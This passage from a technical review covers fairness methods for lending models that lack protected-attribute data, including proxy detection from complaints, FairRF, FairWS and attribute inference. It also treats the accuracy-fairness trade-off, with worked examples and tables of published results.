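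In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally forbids creditors from asking applicants about their race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. But when people apply for a loan to buy or refinance their main home, the lender must ask for their ethnicity, race, sex, marital status and age so that regulators can monitor compliance, although applicants may decline to answer. A lender may also ask as part of a self-test of its own compliance with the Act. A mortgage lender therefore probably has data on race, but a credit card company usually doesn't.

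Regulation B also forbids lenders from taking race into account when they evaluate an applicant's creditworthiness, which rules out race as a model input. It is less clear whether the rule forbids lenders from using race just to choose the model's features.

### Finding proxies from complaints

A lender without data on race may still receive complaints from people who think it treated them unfairly. *Interventional Fairness with Indirect Knowledge of Unobserved Protected Attributes* (Galhotra, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2021) uses such complaints to find proxies, defined as features that the protected attribute affects directly. The method then selects features by removing the proxies. It assumes that the people who complain belong to the same disadvantaged group.

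Suppose there are two groups of equal size. In the first, 80% of people live in certain postcodes and 70% prefer letters in a language other than English. In the second, the figures are 20% and 10%. The two features are independent within each group but dependent in the full data, because both depend on the group. In the full data, 58% of people in those postcodes prefer another language, compared with 22% elsewhere. If only members of the first group complain, 70% of complainants prefer another language in every postcode. The dependence disappears because all the complainants belong to one group.

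The algorithm looks for this pattern in every pair of features. If neither feature affects the other directly, it treats both as proxies when they meet two conditions:

1. In the full data, they remain dependent whichever other features the test conditions on.
2. Among the complaints, some set of other features makes them independent.

Conversely, unrelated features can become dependent among the people a lender refuses. Suppose the lender refuses anyone with a low income or a poor repayment history, and the two are unrelated. Among the people it refuses, those with a high income must all have a poor history, so the features are dependent. Galhotra and colleagues use this pattern to recognise features that influenced the refusals or the complaints. They give each feature two yes-or-no labels, one for whether it is a proxy and one for whether it influenced the complaints. Each pair of tests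 rules out some combinations of labels, and a solver finds the labels consistent with all the tests. The lender can remove any feature whose status remains undecided, to be safe.

The method can miss proxies that influenced the complaints. Any two such proxies are dependent in both sets of data, so the tests can identify each one only by pairing it with a proxy that did not influence the complaints. Such a proxy may be hard to find, because complaints follow refusals and the lender's model may use every feature when deciding whom to refuse.

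The number of tests needed to check every possible set of other features grows exponentially. When the causal graph has few arrows, each pair usually needs only one test, which conditions on all the other features. In synthetic data with five proxies among 20 to 100 features, the algorithm found all five when about a fifth of the pairs had a causal link. When half or three-quarters of the pairs were linked, it found 83% of the proxies and left the others undecided. On Adult and German Credit, it found 95% of the proxies in causal graphs from earlier research.

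Galhotra and colleagues also measured fairness on three real datasets, hiding race in Adult and MEPS, and age in German Credit. They trained logistic regression on the original data and on a balanced version and compared the odds difference between groups.

| Training data | Accuracy, all features | Accuracy, proxies removed | Odds difference, all features | Odds difference, proxies removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
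| Adult | 80% | 79% | 0.06 | 0.025 |
| Adult, balanced | 65% | 78% | 0.38 | 0.068 |
| MEPS | 86% | 85% | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| MEPS, balanced | 77% | 77% | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| German Credit | 79% | 74% | 0.12 | 0.075 |
| German Credit, balanced | 72% | 70% | 0.13 | 0.06 |

Removing the proxies narrowed the odds difference in every row, though barely on the balanced MEPS data. The largest improvement, on the balanced Adult data, is hard to believe. Logistic regression can give a useless feature a weight close to zero, so it should not gain 13 points of accuracy from losing a few features. The model with all the features was probably poorly fitted.

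A bigger problem is that Galhotra and colleagues created the complaints themselves, by randomly picking fewer than 100 people from the disadvantaged group who had received a bad outcome. This used the hidden attribute and guaranteed that the assumption about complainants held. Real complaints also come from other people. If 30% of complainants in the example above belonged to the other group, 64% of complainants in the postcodes would prefer another language, compared with 32% elsewhere. This 32-point difference is almost as large as the 36-point difference in the full data, so with enough complaints the tests would detect it and fail to identify the two features as proxies.

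Having few complaints can cause the opposite mistake, where the algorithm labels features as proxies when they aren't. Suppose two features that aren't proxies have a correlation of 0.3 because one affects the other. A standard test at the 5% level would detect this correlation about 86% of the time with 100 complaints, but only about 30% with 25. Whenever the test misses it, the features look independent among the complaints and dependent in the full data, so the algorithm labels both as proxies. Galhotra and colleagues found that their method ensured fairness with more than 25 complaints, but it may have done so partly by removing more features than necessary.

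Removing the proxies can also leave indirect effects in place. If race affects income and income affects savings, then income is a proxy by their definition and savings are not. The lender would drop income and keep savings, which still differ by race. Galhotra and colleagues' proof supports the stricter approach of treating the proxies as protected attributes and running a method such as SeqSel. Savings would then fail the first test because they depend on income.

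### Penalising correlation with named features

Experts may know which features are likely proxies even when nobody has data on the protected attribute. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Fair Classifiers Without Sensitive Attributes*, ask them to name these "related features", such as marital status as a proxy for sex. Their method is called FairRF, short for Fairness with Related Features. (A random-forest method from 2026 has the same name but is unrelated.)

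FairRF keeps the related features as inputs and changes only the training, so it does not select features. It minimises

classification loss + η Σⱼ λⱼ |Σᵢ (xᵢⱼ − x̄ⱼ)(ŷᵢ − ȳ)| + β Σⱼ λⱼ²

Here xᵢⱼ is person i's value for related feature j, ŷᵢ is that person's predicted probability, and x̄ⱼ and ȳ are averages. The middle term penalises predictions that correlate with the related features. The developer sets its overall strength, η, and the program learns the weights λⱼ, which cannot be negative and must sum to 1. The last term penalises putting all the weight on one feature.

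In Reid and O'Callaghan's hiring example, a model given applicants' gender used it to offset men's greater experience, and deleting gender removed this correction. An advantage of keeping related features, as FairRF does, is that the model can still use one to make such a correction.

The argument that FairRF also reduces correlation with the protected attribute is geometric. We can picture each variable as an arrow, where the correlation between two variables is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. If a related feature's correlation with race, r, is close to 1, the angle between them is small. Predictions that are uncorrelated with the feature are at a right angle to it, so they are almost at a right angle to race. Their correlation with race can be no larger than √(1 − r²).

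This limit is strict only if r is very high. The table also gives the largest demographic parity gap that could remain in a simple case, which is 1 − r. In this case, the two groups are the same size, half of all people have the related feature, and the lender approves half of those with it and half of those without it.

| Correlation of the related feature with race | Largest correlation of predictions with race | Largest remaining gap, simple case |
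|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 5 points |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 10 points |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 40 points |
| 0.30 | 0.95 | 70 points |
| 0.10 | 0.99 | 90 points |

With a correlation of 0.6, for example, the feature matches the group for 80% of people. The lender could then approve 70% of one group and 30% of the other without any correlation between approval and the feature, but only if its model had other features that reveal race. If the named feature is the model's only source of information about race, the penalty works much better than these limits suggest. FairRF therefore depends on experts naming all the important proxies, or at least one very strong one.

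Even a complete list may not be enough, because the penalty considers each feature separately. Suppose the experts name both coins whose exclusive-or is the protected attribute. A model that approves everyone whose coins differ approves all of one group and none of the other, but the penalty is zero because the model's predictions have no correlation with either coin.

FairRF's method of learning weights can make weak proxies a bigger problem. It sets the weights to minimise the penalty, so features that already have little correlation with the predictions get more weight. Zhao and colleagues examined this in a separate run on Adult, with sex as the protected attribute. The relationship feature had the highest correlation with sex (0.58) but received zero weight. Age and type of employer, with correlations of only 0.05 and 0.14, shared all the weight. On COMPAS, the risk score also received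 zero weight, despite a correlation of 0.27 with race. The largest weight went to a duration feature that had a correlation of 0.30 with race but almost none with the outcome.

Zhao and colleagues consider this a sensible balance because a heavy penalty on a useful feature would reduce accuracy. But their theory then offers almost no protection on the Adult dataset. With a correlation of 0.14, it guarantees only that the correlation between predictions and sex is at most 0.99.

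FairRF nevertheless narrowed the gaps in the main experiments. It used age, relationship and marital status as the related features on Adult, and sex plus two versions of the risk score on COMPAS. The table compares FairRF with ordinary training, a penalty on the actual protected attribute, and deleting the related features. The gaps are in percentage points.

| Method | Adult, accuracy | Adult, equal opportunity | Adult, demographic parity | COMPAS, accuracy | COMPAS, equal opportunity | COMPAS, demographic parity |
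|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.6% | 4.6 | 8.9 | 68.1% | 24.2 | 17.1 |
| Penalty on the actual attribute | 84.5% | 4.0 | 5.8 | 67.4% | 15.4 | 12.2 |
| Related features deleted | 80.1% | 12.4 | 7.1 | 59.5% | 20.5 | 18.5 |
| FairRF | 83.2% | 2.5 | 6.6 | 66.1% | 16.6 | 14.3 |

Deletion, the only one of these methods that selects features, did worse than FairRF on every measure. It lowered accuracy by 5.5 points on Adult and 8.6 on COMPAS, and widened one of the gaps on each dataset. On a third dataset, of law school students, accuracy fell from 80.5% to 79.6% with FairRF and to 76.3% with deletion, and FairRF again had smaller gaps.

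The contribution of the experts' knowledge is less certain. When Zhao and colleagues picked the related features on Adult at random, the demographic parity gap was 5.7 points, smaller than with the experts' choices, although the equal opportunity difference was larger. The demographic parity gap may have been smaller because they measured differences in average predicted probability, not in approval rates. Pulling every prediction a quarter of the way towards the average would cut the Adult gap from 8.9 points to 6.7 without changing how the model ranks people. The choice of features did matter on COMPAS, where random features gave lower accuracy and larger gaps than the experts' features.

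### Inferring the attribute

A lender could also guess each borrower's race from data such as surname and address, and use the guess in place of the real attribute. In the EU, Article 9 would probably still apply, because a guess about someone's race is data about their racial origin.

Learning to guess normally requires some people whose race the developer knows. Zhu and Wang (2022), in *Learning Fair Models without Sensitive Attributes*, propose a method called FairWS that does without them. Someone first names features that are relevant to the protected attribute. FairWS then assumes that two hidden variables produced the data:

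- *a* stands for the protected attribute and affects the relevant features and the outcome.
- *z* stands for everything else about the person and affects all the features and the outcome.

FairWS estimates *a* and *z* for each person with a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress data into hidden variables and reconstruct the data from them. An optional term in the training objective penalizes information shared between *a* and *z*. FairWS then trains a classifier with a penalty on the correlation between its predictions and *a*. Like FairRF, it changes only the training and keeps all the features.

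Zhu and Wang tested whether *a* captured the protected attribute by using *a* to divide people into two clusters and comparing the clusters with the real groups. With the extra term, the AUC was 0.77 for sex on Adult, 0.71 for age on a credit dataset, and 0.79 on a dataset of anime reviews. Clustering the relevant features directly gave AUCs of 0.51 to 0.54, little better than chance.

The result on Adult is less impressive than this comparison makes it look. One of the relevant features was "relationship", which has the value "husband" for about 60% of the men in Adult and practically none of the women. A rule that labels husbands as men and everyone else as women therefore has an AUC of about 0.80. Nothing in the training makes *a* represent sex rather than, say, marriage.

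On Adult, FairWS with the extra term had an accuracy of 83.3%, an equal opportunity difference of 1.3 points and a demographic parity gap of 4.6 points. Both gaps were smaller than those from a penalty that used people's actual sex, but accuracy was 1.2 points lower. Guessing people's sex is unlikely to reduce the gaps more than knowing it, so these differences more likely reflect a stronger penalty.

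The other datasets are unusual choices. On the credit data, the task was to predict whether a client was married. FairWS narrowed the demographic parity gap between age groups from 10.1 points to 7.4, while accuracy fell from 73.1% to 71.9%. On the anime data, the sensitive attribute was whether users gave their favourite titles an average score above 8, which is not a legally protected characteristic.

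### How errors in the guesses distort a measured gap

A lender might use guessed groups to audit a model or to run a wrapper. Suppose it approves 70% of one group and 55% of another group of the same size, a gap of 15 points. It guesses everyone's group and is right for 80% of each. If its mistakes have nothing to do with approval, the people it places in the first group have an approval rate of

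0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 55% = 67%

and those it places in the second have a rate of 58%. The measured gap is 9 points. In general, with mistakes of this kind,

measured gap = true gap × (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

where q₀ and q₁ are the shares of the two guessed groups who really belong to them.

The distortion is worse when one group is small. Suppose the second group makes up a tenth of borrowers and the guesses are still right for 80% of each group. Out of 1,000 borrowers, the lender places 260 in the second group, but only 80 of them belong there. The measured gap is 4.2 points, less than a third of the true gap.

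Mistakes can also exaggerate the gap if they are related to approval. Suppose the lender guesses from postcodes, and its model also uses them:

| | In certain postcodes | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 100 people, 50 approved | 400 people, 300 approved |
| Second group | 400 people, 200 approved | 100 people, 75 approved |

The true approval rates are again 70% and 55%, and the guesses are right for 80% of each group. But the lender now approves 75% of the people it places in the first group and 50% of those it places in the second, so the measured gap is 25 points. A true gap of 15 points and 80% accuracy can therefore produce a measured gap of either 9 or 25 points.

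A wrapper that used these guesses would overstate postcode's contribution to unfairness and could understate that of other proxies. Guesses that are right 80% of the time have a correlation of 0.6 with the true group, so in the simple case described for FairRF, the true gap could be as large as 40 points even if the measured gap were zero.

*Impact on bias mitigation algorithms to variations in inferred sensitive attribute uncertainty* recommends using a guessed yes-or-no attribute to improve fairness only if the guesses are at least 75% accurate. Even at 75% accuracy, if the two groups are equal in size and the mistakes are random, the measured gap between them would be half the true gap. Accuracy is also a poor standard for small groups, because if a group makes up a tenth of borrowers, guessing that nobody belongs to it is 90% accurate.

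A lender that knows how often its guesses are wrong can correct the measured gap, which in the first example means dividing 9 by 0.6. This works only if the mistakes are unrelated to approval, and to check that, the lender needs a sample of people whose real group it knows. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (Elzayn, Black and colleagues) instead gives each person a probability of belonging to each group, which avoids forcing doubtful cases into one group. Errors in these probabilities can still be related to approval, as they can with the postcode guesses.

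### Balancing accuracy over other attributes

Instead of guessing the protected attribute, a developer can try to make a model equally accurate across other attributes, hoping that some of them correlate with it. Majumdar, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Model Prediction Without Using Protected Attribute Information*, tested this on photographs of faces, not on tabular data. Each photograph has 40 yes-or-no labels, such as "grey hair" or "big nose", and the task is to predict one of them. Their algorithm, NPAD, has three steps:

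1. Train an ordinary model and compare its accuracy between people with and without each of the other labels, leaving out sex and age.
2. Choose the label with the largest difference in accuracy. A second label can follow if it also has a large difference and is independent of the first.
3. Combine the chosen labels with the one to predict, and train the network to keep all the combinations apart.

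The chosen labels guide the training but are not inputs to the model. NPAD therefore changes only the training, even though it includes a selection step.

Majumdar and colleagues measured bias with a new formula that simplifies to the difference in accuracy between groups. On CelebA, a dataset of about 200,000 photographs, the difference in accuracy between men and women when predicting grey hair fell from 5.9 points to 3.4 with one chosen label, and to 3.3 with training that used people's actual sex. Averaged over all the labels, the difference between groups defined by both sex and age fell from 8.4 points to 7.1.

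The chosen label's correlation with sex was only 0.11, so it can't explain much of the result for grey hair. Overall accuracy rose from 96.8% to 98.0%, and a model that makes fewer mistakes has less room for a difference in accuracy.

Equal accuracy also doesn't imply equal treatment. When a version of NPAD predicted whether people had a fringe, its accuracy for men and women differed by less than 0.1 percentage points. But it recognised 80% of the women who had one and only 67% of the men who did. The same gap in a lending model would be an equal opportunity difference of 13 points.

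### Why an audit needs some group data

All of these researchers hid the protected attribute from their methods and then used it to measure the results. A lender that lacks the attribute cannot measure results this way. Suppose a file of loan applications omits race, and the lender approved half of the applicants. Both groups might have an approval rate of 50%, or one group might have received every approval. The features, outcomes and predictions in the file could be identical in both cases, so no calculation on the file alone can distinguish them.

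Outside knowledge can rule out some possibilities. For example, census figures might show that most people in a postcode belong to one group. But these figures are also group data, which someone else collected.

*Modeling Techniques for Machine Learning Fairness* (Wan, Zha and colleagues, 2021) summarises eleven fairness measures, ten of which require a known protected attribute. The exception is making the worst-off group's results as good as possible. A developer can pursue this without group data by giving more weight in training to regions of the data where the model makes many mistakes. When Zhao and colleagues tested one such method, adversarially reweighted learning, it narrowed the equal opportunity difference on both the Adult and COMPAS datasets but widened the demographic parity gap, from 8.9 to 14.1 points on Adult and from 17.1 to 28.6 on COMPAS.

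A lender can sometimes put a loose upper limit on a group's error rate without knowing which applicants belong to the group. If a model is wrong about 2% of all applicants, it cannot be wrong about more than 20% of a group that makes up a tenth of them, because at 20% that group would account for every mistake. This limit doesn't show that the groups have similar error rates.

Northeastern University's *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes* reports more encouraging results for training without accurate group data. Methods that ignore protected attributes, or tolerate errors in them, can potentially perform about as well as methods that rely on them. But researchers can make that comparison only on data where they know the groups, and a lender would need similar data to check whether the result holds for its own borrowers.

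The sample doesn't have to include everyone. With 500 people from each group and approval rates of 70% and 55%, the measured gap has a standard error of about 3 points, so the lender could be reasonably confident that the true gap is between 9 and 21 points. With 2,000 people from each group, the range narrows to 12 to 18 points.

Voluntary answers can distort the result. Suppose 60% of approved applicants state their race when asked, compared with 30% of refused applicants. Among those who answer, the two groups' approval rates would be 82% and 71%, so the gap would appear to be 11 points instead of 15. If willingness to answer depends only on approval, the lender can correct this by giving each refused applicant's answer twice the weight. If it also depends on race, the lender would need to know how response rates differ between the groups.

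## How much accuracy fairness costs

A lender that can measure the gap between groups still has to decide how much accuracy it is willing to lose to narrow that gap. The loss in accuracy depends on which features the lender drops, which measure of fairness it uses, and whether it may use group membership in its decisions.

Suppose borrowers belong to two groups of equal size, a and b. The lender knows whether each person lives in a certain area and whether they have a good repayment history. In group a, 80% live in the area, compared with 20% of group b. Half the people in each group have a good history, both inside and outside the area. The chance of repayment depends on these two features alone:

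| | In the area | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Good history | 90% | 40% |
| Poor history | 60% | 10% |

Each of the four profiles makes up a quarter of all borrowers. To be right as often as possible, the lender approves everyone whose chance of repayment is above 50%, which means everyone in the area and nobody else. Its decisions are then correct for (90 + 60 + 60 + 90) / 4 = 75% of people, but it approves 80% of group a and 20% of group b.

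If the lender drops the area, it sees only that 65% of people with a good history repay, compared with 35% of those with a poor history. It approves everyone with a good history, which is half of each group, so the demographic parity gap falls from 60 points to zero. Accuracy falls to 65%. The true positive rates still differ because the lender now refuses everyone with a poor history, and those people repay more often in group a than in group b.

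The lender could instead keep both features and approve the half of each group most likely to repay. This also closes the gap, with 69% accuracy. But people with a good history who live outside the area now have a 75% chance of approval in group b and no chance in group a. The last row of the table shows the results when the lender sets the cut-offs to equalise true positive rates.

| Rule | Accuracy | Approved, a | Approved, b | True positive rate, a | True positive rate, b |
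|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both features, same rule for everyone | 75% | 80% | 20% | 92% | 43% |
| History only | 65% | 50% | 50% | 62% | 71% |
| Both features, likeliest half of each group | 69% | 50% | 50% | 65% | 77% |
| Both features, equal true positive rates | 70.6% | 76% | 60% | 89% | 89% |

Closing the approval gap lowers accuracy by ten points with feature selection and by six with separate cut-offs. The four-point difference comes from ignoring group membership. A lender that has both features but must make the same decision for applicants with the same features can close the gap only by approving as many people outside the area as inside it. The most accurate way to do that is to approve everyone with a good history, so keeping the area feature would not improve its accuracy.

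### What dropping a feature does to accuracy

With unlimited data, removing a feature can never raise the best achievable accuracy, because a lender that has the feature can always ignore it. If p(X) is the chance of repayment for people with features X, the best accuracy is the average of

max( p(X), 1 − p(X) )

over all borrowers. Dropping a feature merges profiles and replaces their chances with an average. When the lender drops the area, people with chances of 90% and 40% merge into a single profile with a chance of 65%. It was right about 90% of the former and 60% of the latter, or 75% overall, and is now right about 65%.

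Accuracy stays the same if dropping a feature merges only profiles that would have received the same decision. Dropping repayment history merges applicants with 90% and 60% chances of repaying into one group with a 75% chance, and the lender still approves everyone in the area. An ordinary selector that picks the single most useful feature would therefore keep the area, which is the proxy.

Real lenders have to estimate these chances from limited records, so using fewer features can help. Suppose the lender has records of 25 people with a good history outside the area, and approves such people if most of the 25 repaid. Their true chance of repaying is 40%, so the lender should refuse them, but it will wrongly approve them about 15% of the time. If it adds an irrelevant feature that splits the 25 into five sets of five, and decides for each set separately, the chance of a mistake for each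 set rises to about 32%. Removing the irrelevant feature would make the model more accurate on new borrowers.

Removing a feature can make decisions more or less fair, even without estimation errors. Suppose the lender approves only people with at least a 70% chance of repayment. With both features, it approves people in the area who have a good repayment history, and the gap is 30 points. Without repayment history, everyone in the area has an estimated chance of 75%, so the lender approves them all and the gap doubles to 60 points. Without the area, nobody reaches 70%, so the lender makes no loans and the gap is zero.

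### The best possible trade-off

Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, prove that for a given set of features, the Pareto front between performance and fairness consists of rules that set a separate cut-off for each group on the probability of a positive outcome. No method can go beyond this front, whether it changes the data, the training or the finished model. The theorem covers many measures of group fairness, including demographic parity and equal opportunity, but not equalized odds, which combines two measures.

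Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, give formulas for the cut-offs. For demographic parity they are

- 1/2 + λ / (2π) for the group with the higher approval rate
- 1/2 − λ / (2π) for the other group

where π is the group's share of the population and λ is the accuracy lost per unit of gap closed. In the lending example, λ is 0.1 and the cut-offs are 0.6 and 0.4. Closing the 60-point gap therefore costs 0.1 × 60 = 6 points of accuracy, as in the table. (Some borrowers sit exactly on these cut-offs, so the lender approves only some of them.)

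The method estimates the whole accuracy-fairness front from each person's group and probability of a positive outcome, without using the features themselves. A developer could use it to compare feature sets before choosing how much fairness to require. However, the estimate's accuracy depends on the accuracy of those probabilities, which on the Adult dataset came from a logistic regression. The front also assumes that decisions may depend on group membership, so it can show more accuracy than a lender could lawfully achieve.

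A model can sometimes approximate separate cut-offs for different groups without using the protected attribute. Wilms and Heitz examined a logistic regression trained on the Adult dataset with an earlier method that balanced accuracy against the demographic parity gap. The protected attribute was not an input, but when the gap was narrow, the model in effect applied a lower cut-off to one group than to the other. Other features must have carried information about group membership. Removing those proxies would make it harder to approximate separate cut-offs, so closing the gap could reduce accuracy more.

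A rule on the Pareto front can still be unacceptable. When Wilms and Heitz measured fairness by the benefit or harm that decisions bring, some rules on the front approved the members of one group who were least likely to succeed. Their example was a treatment that helps patients who have a disease and harms those who do not.

### Why the measure matters

When base rates differ between groups, a classifier that satisfies demographic parity must make some errors, even with perfect information. *A Multi-Objective Evaluation Framework* (Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof by Zhao and Gordon that the difference in base rates sets a minimum error for any fair classifier. For demographic parity, suppose a lender approves the same share r of both groups. Its error rate in a group with base rate p must be at least |r − p|, so the two groups' error rates add up to at least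 the difference in base rates.

In the lending example, 65% of group a and 35% of group b repay. Under demographic parity, the two groups' error rates must therefore add up to at least 30 points, and accuracy cannot exceed 85%. A lender that knew exactly who would repay would lose 15 points of accuracy under demographic parity but none under equal opportunity, because it would already approve everyone who repays. Better features can thus increase the accuracy loss from demographic parity while reducing the loss from equal opportunity.

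*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) similarly concludes from earlier research that enforcing measures such as demographic parity tends to reduce accuracy, while equalizing error rates often reduces it little or not at all. However, equal opportunity lowers accuracy by 4.4 points in the lending example, where the features predict repayment only moderately well.

### When the data create the trade-off

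Some of the measured loss of accuracy may come from poor data about one group. In *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019) assume that the recorded outcomes are correct but that the features separate qualified from unqualified people less clearly in the disadvantaged group.

In their example, half of the applicants in each group are qualified. Qualified applicants in both groups average 4 on an exam, while unqualified applicants average 0 in the advantaged group and 1 in the disadvantaged group. Scores vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 1. The most accurate pass marks are 2 for the advantaged group and 2.5 for the disadvantaged group. With these pass marks, 2.3% of qualified applicants in the advantaged group fail, compared with 6.7% in the disadvantaged group.

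Lowering the disadvantaged group's pass mark to 2 equalises these rates but lets in more unqualified applicants, raising the group's overall error rate from 6.7% to 9.1%. Raising the advantaged group's pass mark instead makes decisions about that group less accurate. Dutta, Wei and colleagues prove, using an approximation to the error rates, that this conflict between equal rates and accuracy arises whenever the features separate qualified from unqualified applicants less well in one group, and disappears when they do so equally well in both.

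They also prove that there is always an ideal dataset on which the fair rule would be the most accurate. Here, it is one in which unqualified applicants in the disadvantaged group also score 0 on average. I would not read too much into this theorem, because it shows that such data can be described mathematically but doesn't show whether the real applicants would look like that if the exam were better.

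The paper also shows that an additional feature makes it easier to separate a group's qualified members from its unqualified ones if and only if it adds information about the outcome that the existing features lack. If the disadvantaged group took a second exam on which qualified people averaged 2 and unqualified people 1, its lowest possible error rate would fall from 6.7% to 5.7%. Conversely, dropping a feature that is informative mainly about the disadvantaged group makes that group harder to judge and can create the conflict between fairness and accuracy that the developer wants to remove.

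*Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a paper on property tax assessments, cites cases in which researchers improved both accuracy and fairness by collecting more data or by accounting for bias in their existing data.

### When the recorded outcomes are biased

If the recorded outcomes are biased, a fairer model may only appear to be less accurate. Suppose the lender's records count late payments as defaults only for people outside the area, and that people with the same history actually repay equally often inside and outside it. The true chance of repayment is then 90% with a good history and 60% without one. Approving by history is 65% accurate whether it is judged by the records or by actual repayment. Approving by area is 75% accurate judged by the records, but only 50% accurate judged by actual repayment.

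Wick and colleagues simulated fair outcomes in test data and found that fairness and accuracy rose together, according to *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025). They concluded that accuracy measured on biased outcomes is itself biased. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) changed some of the disadvantaged group's positive outcomes to negative before training. These changes affected fairness much more than having too few people from that group in the data, mainly by lowering the group's true positive rate.

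But these researchers knew which outcomes were biased because they had made the changes themselves. A lender usually doesn't know which of its recorded outcomes are biased. If it assumes that group b's defaults are recording errors, any policy that approves more of group b will look more accurate. To identify the actual errors, it would need independent evidence, such as payment records that show which "defaults" were late payments.

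### Small costs in public policy

In some real decisions, closing a fairness gap has hardly reduced accuracy. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied four problems in which an organisation can help only a limited number of cases and uses a model to choose them. Three came from their work with governments, and the fourth used public data from DonorsChoose, a site where teachers raise money for their classrooms.

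Rodolfa and colleagues measured accuracy by precision, the share of selected cases that had the predicted problem, and fairness by the ratio of true positive rates between groups. They trained models on past data, set a separate cut-off for each group to equalise these rates, and tested the result on later data. Precision changed by less than one percentage point in all four tasks, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

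One of the largest gaps was in Johnson County, Kansas, where the model chose 500 people with mental health needs who were at risk of returning to jail. Before the adjustment, it identified white people who needed help at a rate 40% to 100% higher than Black people who needed help. Afterwards, the rates were nearly equal.

Accuracy probably fell so little because the models selected only the cases with the highest scores. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that people just above and just below the cut-off have similar levels of need, so swapping some of them has little effect on accuracy. In the lending example, by contrast, closing the gap means refusing people with a 60% chance of repayment and approving people with a 40% chance. Rodolfa and colleagues expect a larger loss of accuracy when an organisation has room to help more people, although precision hardly changed across the list lengths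 they tried in Kansas.

These results come from using separate cut-offs for each group, not from feature selection, and applying the cut-offs requires knowing each person's group at the time of the decision. Using group membership this way may be acceptable for a programme that offers help, but Regulation B prohibits US lenders from doing so with race.

### Feature selection compared with other methods

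*An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani, 2021) compares several methods, including deleting the protected attribute, on the same four problems. The last column of the table shows the effect of deletion.

| Problem | Features | Cases selected | Groups compared | Effect of deleting the protected attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return to jail, Kansas | 3,465 | 500 | Race | Slightly less fair on average |
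| Unsafe housing, San Jose | 1,657 | 500 | Neighbourhood income | None |
| School dropout, El Salvador | 220 | 10,000 | Age relative to school year | Somewhat fairer, moderately less precise |
| Unfunded school projects, US | 319 | 1,000 | School poverty | Somewhat fairer |

Deletion never removed the whole gap. Resampling the training data and training with fairness constraints also gave inconsistent results. Only the methods with separate cut-offs consistently removed the gaps, and without an appreciable loss of precision.

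Lamba and colleagues also trained many models and tried to choose one that was both accurate and fair, which generally meant giving up a lot of precision. This is discouraging for wrappers, which choose among models in a similar way. However, the models differed in type and settings, not in their features, and a search designed to find fairer subsets might do better.

The largest comparison of fairness methods, Cruz and Hardt's *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023), did not include feature selection. They trained 11,000 models, mostly on recent US census data with between 0.6 and 2.3 million records per task, then took the most accurate model for each task and adjusted its cut-offs by race. At every level of equalized odds, the adjusted model was at least as accurate as every model trained with another fairness method. The method most similar to feature selection, which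 transforms the features to remove their correlation with race, gave poor trade-offs between accuracy and fairness on every dataset.

Cruz and Hardt point out two mistakes in earlier comparisons. Researchers often compared fairness methods built on different underlying models, so a better model could be mistaken for a better method. They also compared a method that closed the gap between groups completely with others that only narrowed it. Cruz and Hardt corrected for both by "unprocessing" each fair model, which means choosing new cut-offs for each group to make the model as accurate as possible with no fairness requirement. The resulting accuracy shows how much predictive information the model contains.

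The same test shows that removing a feature can reduce accuracy more than adjusting cut-offs does. In the lending example, the model that uses both repayment history and area is 75% accurate when its cut-offs leave the approval gap open and 69% accurate when they close it. The model that uses only repayment history is at most 65% accurate, whatever cut-offs the lender sets for each group, because adjusting them cannot restore the missing information about area.

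Few studies directly compare feature selection with other kinds of bias mitigation, and their results are mixed. Feature selection never produced the most accurate of the models that met Jones and colleagues' fairness rule, and deleting suspected proxies reduced accuracy more than FairRF's penalty on them did. But the features that Galhotra and colleagues selected stayed fair when the strength of the bias changed, while methods that altered the training data did not.

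Reweighting, a popular alternative that keeps all the features, also has drawbacks. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* compared three ways of weighting the training data on eleven datasets. Weights found by a genetic algorithm often gave the best trade-offs, especially for demographic parity. But simulations in *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) showed that reweighting can shift errors onto small groups, particularly those with high base rates, while overall accuracy hardly changes. If a group makes up 5% of borrowers, a ten-point fall in its accuracy lowers overall accuracy by only half a point. Studies of feature selection that report only overall accuracy could miss the same kind of harm.

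### The costs that selection studies report

The table gives one result for each method whose loss in accuracy is available. The baseline is a model with all the features or an ordinary selector, except for the survey method, where it is the most accurate subset of features.

| Method | Data | Change in predictive performance | Change in fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping protected and inadmissible features (Salazar and colleagues) | Adult | F1 score, 68 to 61 | Fairness score out of 100, 22 to 87 |
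| Dropping suspected proxies (Zhao and colleagues) | Adult | Accuracy, 85.6% to 80.1% | Parity gap, 8.9 to 7.1 points; equal opportunity difference, 4.6 to 12.4 |
| FUFS | Online comments | Clustering accuracy, 80% to 70% | Balance, 0.01 to 0.41 (0.5 is best) |
| SeqSel, tested by Ling and colleagues | COMPAS | Accuracy, 67.6% to 63.0% | Parity gap, 24.1 to 10.4 points |
| FairCFS | COMPAS | Accuracy, 67.6% to 57.2% | Parity gap, 24.1 to 3.5 points |
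| FairSFS | COMPAS | Accuracy, 67.3% to 57.1% | Parity gap, 21.3 to 1.8 points |
| Pareto search, fairest subset (Rehman and colleagues) | Adult | F1 score, 0.719 to 0.001 | Parity gap, 17.7 to under 0.1 points |
| Accuracy-first search (Brookhouse and Freitas) | Adult | Geometric mean, 0.76 to 0.65 | Parity gap, 24 to 15 points |
| FairExp | Adult | F1 score, 68 to 64 | Fairness score out of 100, 22 to 81 |
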